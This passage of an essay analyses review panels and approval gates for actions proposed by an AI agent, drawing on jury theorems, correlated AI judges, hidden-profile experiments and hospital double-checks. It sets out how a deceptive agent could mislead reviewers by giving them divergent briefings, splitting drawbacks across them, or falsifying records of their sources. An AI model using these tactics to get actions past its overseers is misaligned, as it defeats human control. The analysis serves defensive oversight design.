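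Exact displays help only if people read them, and the agent's file runs to several hundred lines. The experiment with 80 volunteers suggested that reviewers also need the user's original instructions and the earlier events to judge whether a command belongs there.

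## Why a shared view is not independent evidence

Exact displays and matching fingerprints can ensure that all five reviewers read the same text of the database change and that the gate executes that text. To judge whether the change is safe, reviewers also need facts that aren't in the file, such as who runs the reporting program and how its account has been used. If they all take those facts from one report, an error in that report misleads all five, just as one false display misled every signer at Bybit.

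### Five opinions and one report

The classic argument for consulting several people is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury has the same chance, above 50%, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and suppose they err independently. As the jury grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth.

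For five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421,

or about 94%. Now suppose that all five rely on one report, which is false one time in ten and then misleads everyone. When the report is true, the majority is right 94% of the time as before, and when it is false, the majority is always wrong. The overall figure is 0.9 × 0.942, or about 85%.

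Most of that fall has a simple cause, which is that each reviewer is now right only 72% of the time. To see what sharing the report does by itself, compare reviewers who are also right 72% of the time but each have their own evidence:

| Reviewers | Own evidence, each right 80% | Own evidence, each right 72% | One shared report, each right 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72% |
| 5 | 94% | 86% | 85% |
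| 11 | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 90% |

With five reviewers, sharing one report lowers the majority's chance of being right by only about one percentage point. The loss increases as the panel grows, because a panel with one report can never be right more than 90% of the time. Dietrich and List (2004) prove the general result in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, then as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

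They show how Condorcet's assumption that jurors err independently can fail, using an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and hears that ten jurors have voted to acquit. She will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the jurors erred independently, she could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten. Secret ballots don't help, because the jurors are misled by the same evidence and aren't copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other common causes of error, including shared concepts, shared methods, and a hot and noisy room.

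Even unanimous approval from a large panel may then be too weak to act on. Suppose, as before, that 30% of changes are safe, and that the report is wrong about 10% of safe changes and 10% of dangerous ones. If a thousand reviewers interpret the report perfectly and all approve, the chance that the change is safe is (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 79%. A company that wants to be 90% sure can't reach that level by asking more people to read the same report.

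### Nine judges worth two

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes when the evidence is accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave the same questions to nine AI models from seven families. In the main test, each model judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

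The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, with the same individual weaknesses and the same mix of easy and hard questions, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Kohli expresses the dependence as a number of effective votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, the panel is worth

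k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.2. Five of them were already worth 2.0, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

The nine models are older than today's best, and the five reviewers in the database example are people. By the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets, which suggests that people share fewer mistakes. Those scores probably overstate the annotators' independence, because their own majority determined the correct answers. Still, a company that replaces its reviewers with five AI models from different suppliers shouldn't count on five independent opinions.

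### The fewest faults that could open the gate

Correlations come from past decisions, but a company may want to know before a vote how badly one faulty source could affect it. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a measure for this, the structural epistemic cut. The company lists the faults that could occur upstream of its reviewers, such as an outdated data feed or a corrupted document, and notes which reviewers each fault could reach. It also lists one private fault for each reviewer, to cover mistakes that affect nobody else. The cut is the smallest number of faults that together could reach enough reviewers to authorise the action.

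The main example is a three-of-five rule. Suppose the security engineer, the database administrator and the operations engineer all consult a dashboard of the reporting account's activity. The dashboard draws on stored measurements that stopped updating last week, so it doesn't show that the account has since begun copying customer records. This one fault affects three reviewers, enough to authorise the change, so the cut is 1. The lawyer and the product manager may have excellent evidence of their own, but the change can pass without their votes.

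If one source reaches several reviewers and everyone else has separate evidence, the cut depends on the number of approvals required:

| Reviewers who rely on the shared source | Three of five | Four of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 (nobody shares) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Raising the threshold therefore helps only if some reviewers don't rely on the shared source.

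He and Yu prove that a panel of any size can have a cut of 1. If a single fault reaches every reviewer on a panel of a thousand, it reaches everyone in any group whose approval is enough to authorise the action, so the cut is at most 1. It can't be zero, because authorising an action takes at least one reviewer. The proof works for every rule under which an extra approval never turns a yes into a no.

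They also prove that adding reviewers never raises the cut if the threshold stays the same. The smallest set of faults that reaches three of the original five reviewers still reaches those three after more people join, and those three can still authorise the action. The cut therefore can't rise, but it may fall. If five reviewers start with separate sources, the cut is 3. If the company then adds two more who both use the security engineer's dashboard, one fault in the dashboard reaches three people and the cut falls to 1. The p(1 + n/k) formula for private briefings is another reason not to enlarge a panel without raising the threshold.

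The result also depends on how far back the company traces each reviewer's evidence. If two reviewers use different monitoring programs that query the same database, their evidence looks separate unless the company traces it to that database. He and Yu prove that discovering a shared origin can lower the cut but never raise it. An estimate based on a hasty inventory of sources is therefore likely to be too high.

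### What the cut assumes

He and Yu prove that an unsafe approval requires at least as many faults as the cut, but only under two demanding assumptions. The company must know exactly who relied on what, or at least never overlook a dependency, and every mistaken approval must trace back to a fault on the list. If the agent supplies the record of which sources each reviewer used, it can invent separate origins and make the cut look higher than it is. He and Yu recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared and requiring verifiable records where somebody might falsify them.

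He and Yu's evidence consists of proofs and simulations. In one simulation, three reviewers voted by majority on unsafe actions after one source had failed. When all three used that source, they approved 97.3% of the actions. Giving them three different model names lowered this only to 96.8%, while giving them separate sources lowered it to 6.7%. He and Yu chose the error rates behind these figures, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't measure how real reviewers behave. The simulation also leaves out mistakes that models share because their reasoning is similar, the kind Kohli measured. He and Yu have prepared a set of 120 tasks for testing real models, but report no results from it.

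The cut also penalises thoroughness. A reviewer who checks two sources counts as exposed to a fault in either one, although the second source may help her catch an error in the first. If all five reviewers carefully read the same five sources, a fault in any source reaches everyone and the cut is 1, the same as if they had all read a single report. He and Yu acknowledge that a fault may reach a reviewer without misleading her. A low cut is therefore a reason to examine a panel more closely, but it doesn't prove that one fault would defeat the panel.

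In their July paper on quorums that are honest but wrong, He and Yu examine how many approvals a gate must require to stop a dangerous action. They call a reviewer "honest" if she follows the voting procedure, even if she judges wrongly. If at most f reviewers are dishonest and at most e honest ones wrongly approve the same dangerous action, the gate stops it as long as it requires more than f + e approvals. With one dishonest reviewer and two mistaken ones, requiring four approvals is enough to stop the action. But if one reviewer on a panel of five is dishonest and a shared report misleads the other four, no threshold works, because the gate would have to require more approvals than there are reviewers.

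The difficulty is finding e. He and Yu point out that two panels can have the same individual error rates and the same correlation between each pair of reviewers, yet differ greatly in how often a whole quorum errs together. A company would have to estimate the frequency of that rare event directly, from test cases with known answers. He and Yu also prove that if some event would mislead enough reviewers to authorise an action, a dangerous action gets through at least as often as that event happens. Adding reviewers who would be misled by the same event doesn't lower this minimum rate.

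### Counting sources

A gate can account for this by counting the sources behind approvals instead of the approvals, so three reviewers who relied on one dashboard would count once. Suppose three sources are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, and reviewers read them correctly. A gate that follows a single source passes 10% of dangerous changes, and one that requires two of the three sources to support the change passes 2.8%. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that, for payments AI monitors could check against independent records, counting sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

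Counting only sources would ignore the reviewers' own mistakes, so He and Yu keep the ordinary vote and add a minimum cut. If the vote goes against the change, the gate blocks it. If the vote is in favour but the cut is too low, the company has to replace some reviewers, find separate evidence or change the threshold, and then hold a new vote.

### When reviewers always agree

A company without a reliable map of its sources can look at how often its reviewers disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how much disagreement to expect. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, they all agree with probability

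pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ.

Five independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time should be unanimous only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.328). Ten unanimous votes in a row would happen by chance about once in 70,000 attempts. Constant unanimity therefore suggests that the reviewers depend on one another or on a common source. Kohli's nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have agreed on about 30 if all the items had been equally hard.

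Reviewers can also be unanimous without any dependence between them. If they are each right 99% of the time on routine changes, independent reviewers will all agree on 95% of those changes. Suppose half the changes are routine and reviewers are right only 61% of the time on the harder half. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but independent reviewers would all agree on 52% of the changes. Sasahara and colleagues recommend adjusting for difficulty and for differences in skill before treating unanimity as evidence of dependence.

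The test can also miss a shared report that is usually right. With the report that is false one time in ten, the five reviewers are unanimous about 40% of the time. A company that had tested them only with accurate reports would expect 33%, and might need several hundred decisions to notice the difference. If the company instead measures accuracy on real outcomes, it finds that each reviewer is right 72% of the time. Five independent reviewers with that accuracy would be unanimous on only 20% of changes. The gap between 20% and 40% is easy to see, but the company can calculate it only after learning how the changes turned out.

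In this example, unanimous panels are right less often than split ones. All five reviewers are wrong whenever the report is false, so unanimous panels are right only 75% of the time. A split vote happens only when the report is true, and the majority is then right 91% of the time. Real panels are rarely this extreme. When Kohli's models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% expected if they were independent but still above the panel's average of 72.0%.

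### Same proposal, separate evidence

Defences against an agent that tells reviewers different things seem to conflict with defences against one that tells them all the same lie. Comparing briefings exposes only the first kind of agent. If each reviewer gathers her own evidence, a false statement will probably contradict what one of them found. But differences between reviewers are then normal, so an agent that tells the engineer and the administrator different things can more easily blame the conflict on their sources.

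One way to avoid this problem is to show all reviewers the same proposal, give each one evidence from a different source, and have them record their judgments before comparing them. He and Yu's set of test tasks uses most of this design, and no reviewer sees the others' evidence or knows who the others are. In one task, the proposed action is to delete a copy of an orders database. The cloud provider's usage figures wrongly show no activity, while the network traffic records and the database's own status page show that programs are still using the copy. Three reviewers who all read the usage figures may all approve the deletion, but if each reads a different source, two have reason to refuse.

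For the change to the access rules, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Software outside the agent's control shows all five reviewers the exact file, with its number and fingerprint. Any explanation from the agent goes to everyone in the same words.
2. The administrator applies the change to a test copy of the database and lists what the reporting account can then do. The security engineer examines the network records, the lawyer checks the contract with whoever runs the reporting program, the operations engineer measures the load, and the product manager asks the people who want the reports.
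3. Each reviewer records a judgment, the reasons for it and the sources behind it. The software keeps these hidden until all five are in.
4. The reviewers then read one another's records, discuss them and cast their final votes.

The agent can no longer show reviewers different versions of the file or its explanation without producing copies that don't match. A false statement in the explanation, such as that the account may only read records, conflicts with the result of the administrator's test. This works only if the agent can't alter the test copy or the network records.

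Reviewers' judgments need to be recorded before they talk because discussion changes how much those judgments count as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who deliberate share their sources, so each of them knows more but their judgments become less independent. Deliberation usually improves individual judgment, though it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people follow whoever spoke first. Recording judgments beforehand lets the company keep the independent judgments and still benefit from the discussion. The company also needs that record for the unanimity test, since agreement after an hour's conversation is little evidence of independence.

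The final vote can still go wrong when reviewers hold different evidence. In He and Yu's tasks, each accurate source contains enough information to decide the case alone, so two reviewers with good evidence can outvote one with bad evidence. In the database example, the sources cover different matters, and the administrator's test may be the only source that reveals the permission to delete records. Under a three-of-five rule, the other reviewers could then outvote the one person who found the danger. Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping a minority's warning of serious risk visible even when a system presents a single combined answer. A gate could go further and hold the change until somebody has checked any refusal that cites specific evidence. But one careless or hostile reviewer could then delay every change.

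### What separate evidence costs

Critics can object that this asks too much of busy people. Reading a briefing takes minutes, while testing the change on a copy of the database, checking a contract and telephoning the reporting team might take a day, so the company loses much of what it gained by letting an agent do the work. Using only a few sources would reduce this work and keep most of the benefit. If each source is independently wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides, going from one source to three reduces wrong decisions from 10% to 2.8%, and going to five reduces them only to 0.9%. Software can also collect some of the evidence, such as the list of permissions before and after the change. Kohli's results suggest the company could save money with a smaller panel, since the last four of the nine judges added the equivalent of only 0.2 independent votes.

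Scarcity is harder to overcome, because independent sources may not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unlimited supply of independent evidence as at most approximately realistic, and only where people can produce new evidence, for example by running experiments. Even then, several doctors who test one patient for a virus may all get the wrong result because of something in the patient's body. The company can test permissions as often as it likes, but it may have only one record of who runs the reporting program. The network records, the test copy and the usage figures may also sit on systems that the agent administers, which would make the agent a single point of failure for all of them. For a prediction, such as whether a contractor will keep a password safe, there may be no separate evidence.

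If there is only one source, the company gains more by checking it than by adding reviewers. In the shared-report example, increasing the panel from five reviewers to eleven raises the majority's accuracy from 84.8% to 89.0%. Keeping five reviewers but halving how often the report is false, from 10% to 5%, raises accuracy to 89.5%.

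## Whether reviewers who confer notice that their information differs

Many defences against a misleading intermediary end with reviewers comparing briefings, joining a call or discussing their separate evidence before a final vote. This helps only if reviewers who hold different facts discover the difference when they talk. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether groups do this, and have found that they often don't.

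### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The 16 facts about Candidate A included eight good points and four bad ones, while those about B and C included four of each. The remaining facts were neutral. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, so A was the best by students' own standards.

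Each participant read about the candidates alone and then joined a group of four to pick one. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read ten facts about each candidate. One version gave everyone A's bad points but split up the good ones, and did the reverse for B:

| Candidate | All the facts | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad |
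| B | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile* because the best option stays hidden until someone puts the members' facts together. If each member had mentioned the two good points about A that only they had read, the group would have known all eight.

Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In the version shown in the table, discussion made matters slightly worse. The share of members who preferred A fell from 25% to 20%, and the share who preferred B rose from 61% to 75%. In another version, half of each group read facts that favoured B and half read facts that favoured C. Stasser and Titus had expected this disagreement to make groups search harder, but these groups chose A no more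 often.

The students knew from the instructions that their information might differ. But the researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to work from memory, a disadvantage that reviewers can avoid.

An agent could arrange the facts about the database change in the same way without writing a false sentence. It would put every benefit in all five briefings and each drawback in only one. For example, only the lawyer would read that an outside contractor runs the reporting program, and only the security engineer would read that the account can connect from outside the company. Each reviewer would weigh all the benefits against a single drawback.

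### Why the missing facts stay missing

Stasser and Titus explain the result by two biases in what people bring up. The first is that the more people know a fact, the more likely at least one of them is to mention it. Suppose each of the five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact she knows. A fact in all five briefings then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 30% for a fact in only one briefing.

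In the earlier case of the two true briefings, at least one reviewer would have both facts needed to see the danger if the engineer mentioned the outside connections to the administrator, or the administrator mentioned the customer table to the engineer. If each independently has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Whoever hears the other's fact must still put it together with their own.

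People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. Such facts come to mind more easily, and groups expect their members to argue for their own side. This would probably lower the 51%, since both specialists were inclined to approve. The students' memories fit this explanation. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided information remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all read beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of the winner's bad points, although their colleagues had new ones to share.

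First impressions therefore mattered. In 31 of the 56 groups, at least three of the four members started out preferring the same candidate, and 30 of those groups chose that candidate. If reviewers behave similarly, an agent that has three of them leaning towards approval before the call will probably get its action approved under a three-of-five rule.

Later experiments mostly agree. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. According to *Consilience* (2026), it found that groups discussed substantially more shared information than unique information and were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information.

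### What helps people share

Longer meetings would not necessarily help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed, not on how much it discussed the facts everyone already had.

Appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option, may help. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

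The kind of question may matter too. Stasser and Titus deliberately chose a matter of judgement. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. A company could therefore ask reviewers to settle a list of factual questions, such as "Does this file let the reporting account delete records?", before they discuss whether to approve the change, which is a matter of judgement.

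People tend to judge new facts by how well they fit the option they already favour. Experiments on this habit suggest that almost half of groups would miss the best option even after exchanging all their facts. This is another reason for reviewers to see the whole file before they form an opinion, instead of hearing the rest from colleagues afterwards.

### Groups of language models

A company that uses AI models as reviewers might hope that they will share information more systematically than people do. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks.

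In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people: North Hill, East Town or West City. All four know that both towns have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns, but people can still reach the hill by road.

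Li and colleagues ran the tasks on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, the agents gave the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from about 22% before discussion to 67.1% afterwards, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano did not improve. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% with full information. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 23.3% on the same tasks.

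Part of the gap comes from how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and they kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some. This selection explains the low scores before discussion, but not why the scores didn't improve much afterwards.

The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group of its copies did, so a company that wants a panel of AI reviewers should test the whole panel with information divided among the reviewers.

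Telling agents about the problem helped only a little. On the three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when agents were told that they had different information, and 46.7% when they were all told to share everything they knew. With full information, it scored 73.3%. Longer discussion did not solve the problem either. The score peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% at 20, though with only three tasks the drop may be due to chance.

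Larger groups generally did worse. Groups of three reached 51.4% and groups of seven only 2.3%. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each of the larger sizes, and groups of six did better than groups of five. These figures are too weak to support a precise rule about panel size.

Changing the procedure made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues compared several procedures on 18 tasks:

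| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises what the others have disclosed after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The bottom row suggests that the models could combine the facts well once they had them, and failed because they didn't share them. The improvements may be smaller on other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion across the full set of 65, so these 18 seem to have been unusually hard for it.

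For AI reviewers, then, the obvious remedy is to skip the conversation and give each one the complete file and all five briefings, since reading several hundred extra lines takes very little compute. Using the summarising agent for sign-off is riskier than the table suggests, because in the experiment it had no reason to leave anything out, whereas many companies would give the job to the agent seeking approval for the change.

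The third procedure may suit people better, because it doesn't require them to read everything. It has two stages:

1. In each of two rounds, every participant offers one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason why the current favourite may be wrong.
2. Everyone then states the strongest evidence and the main remaining uncertainty, and votes.

The procedure doesn't require anyone to know in advance which facts are missing. For the database change, the lawyer would have to name a fact from her own briefing and a reason against approval, so she would probably mention the contractor. Li and colleagues tried this procedure only on models, but five people could test it in a short call.

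Instructing one agent in four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already did well on those three tasks, from 88.9% to 30.6%. A devil's advocate who improves a human meeting may therefore not improve a panel of models.

### Two nurses and one check

For decades, hospitals have relied on a second nurse to verify the patient, drug and dose before the first nurse gives certain medicines. The check is independent if both nurses work everything out separately, and *primed* if one tells the other what to expect, such as the name of the drug. By this definition, an agent that writes a briefing primes every reviewer who reads it.

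In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of the 3,563 (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%.

Where policy required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 per 100 without. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing, whether or not it harmed the child. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to tell whether independent checking reduces errors, but there is no sign in these figures that primed checking does.

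The results were better when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with the check and 37 without. This may be because nurses asked for a second opinion when they had a doubt, which gave the colleague something specific to look for.

The evidence from other hospitals is thin. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses carry out between about half and almost all of the checks that policy requires. They cite an earlier review that found three good studies, only one of which linked double-checking to fewer errors. A simulation with planted errors gives some support for double-checking. Researchers randomly assigned pairs of nurses to double-check or single-check. Of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check, 7 found the errors and 14 missed them. Of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check,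 2 found the errors, although 4 of the 22 chose to double-check anyway.

The reasons Zhao and colleagues give would also apply in many offices. Nurses are interrupted, have heavy workloads, and may not have a second nurse available. Each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Hospitals also often record only that a second check took place, much as a gate records that a reviewer approved. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and time to do them. A company could do the same by requiring five reviewers for fewer changes and giving them an hour to review each one.

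### When somebody divides the facts on purpose

Neither the students nor the nurses faced an opponent. Stasser and Titus chose who read which facts, but they left the groups alone once the discussion began. An agent could also join the discussion, answer questions, and steer reviewers back to the points they share. These experiments may therefore understate how often reviewers would fail against a determined deceiver.

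Hidden-profile experiments may also overstate how often reviewers would fail to notice that their information differs. The participants had no reason to suspect anyone, whereas reviewers who know that the agent might mislead them could compare their briefings before discussing anything else. The facts in the experiments were also true and consistent with each other. Reviewers should notice a flat contradiction, such as "expires" in one briefing and "permanent" in another, more easily than a missing fact, but the experiments don't test this.

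*BASIS* (2026) notes that disagreement between AI agents in HiddenBench can come from different information and doesn't by itself imply that another agent is deceptive. It instructs agents to consider what the others know or lack, and to avoid treating disagreement as deception. That is sensible advice about colleagues, but when one intermediary has briefed all the reviewers, those who find a conflict should question the intermediary.

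### The OpenAI board

In November 2023, directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, discussed among themselves what they had heard about its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then removed him. The board's public statement alleged that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). He returned five days later, after employees protested.

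Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company, and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). While he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, Ilya Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. In October 2025, he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had told him and a colleague "conflicting things about the way the company would be run" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

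Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". According to Dupré, she also alleged in her testimony that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and said she did not believe this was true.

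According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that his removal was an "incredible betrayal" that surprised him, and that the board gave little justification for it. When asked in cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, he first said he believed so, then said yes.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for a special committee of the new board, conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the removal. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

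Sutskever's testimony suggests that the directors had fewer separate sources than the length of the memo implied. He said most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to the lawyer mentioned in the dispute over the safety board, or to several others named in the memo, because it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

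The database reviewers can investigate more easily than the directors could, because they can open the file if their briefings conflict about whether a permission expires. What an executive tells two people in separate conversations often goes unrecorded, so the directors would have had to question everyone involved, including Altman.
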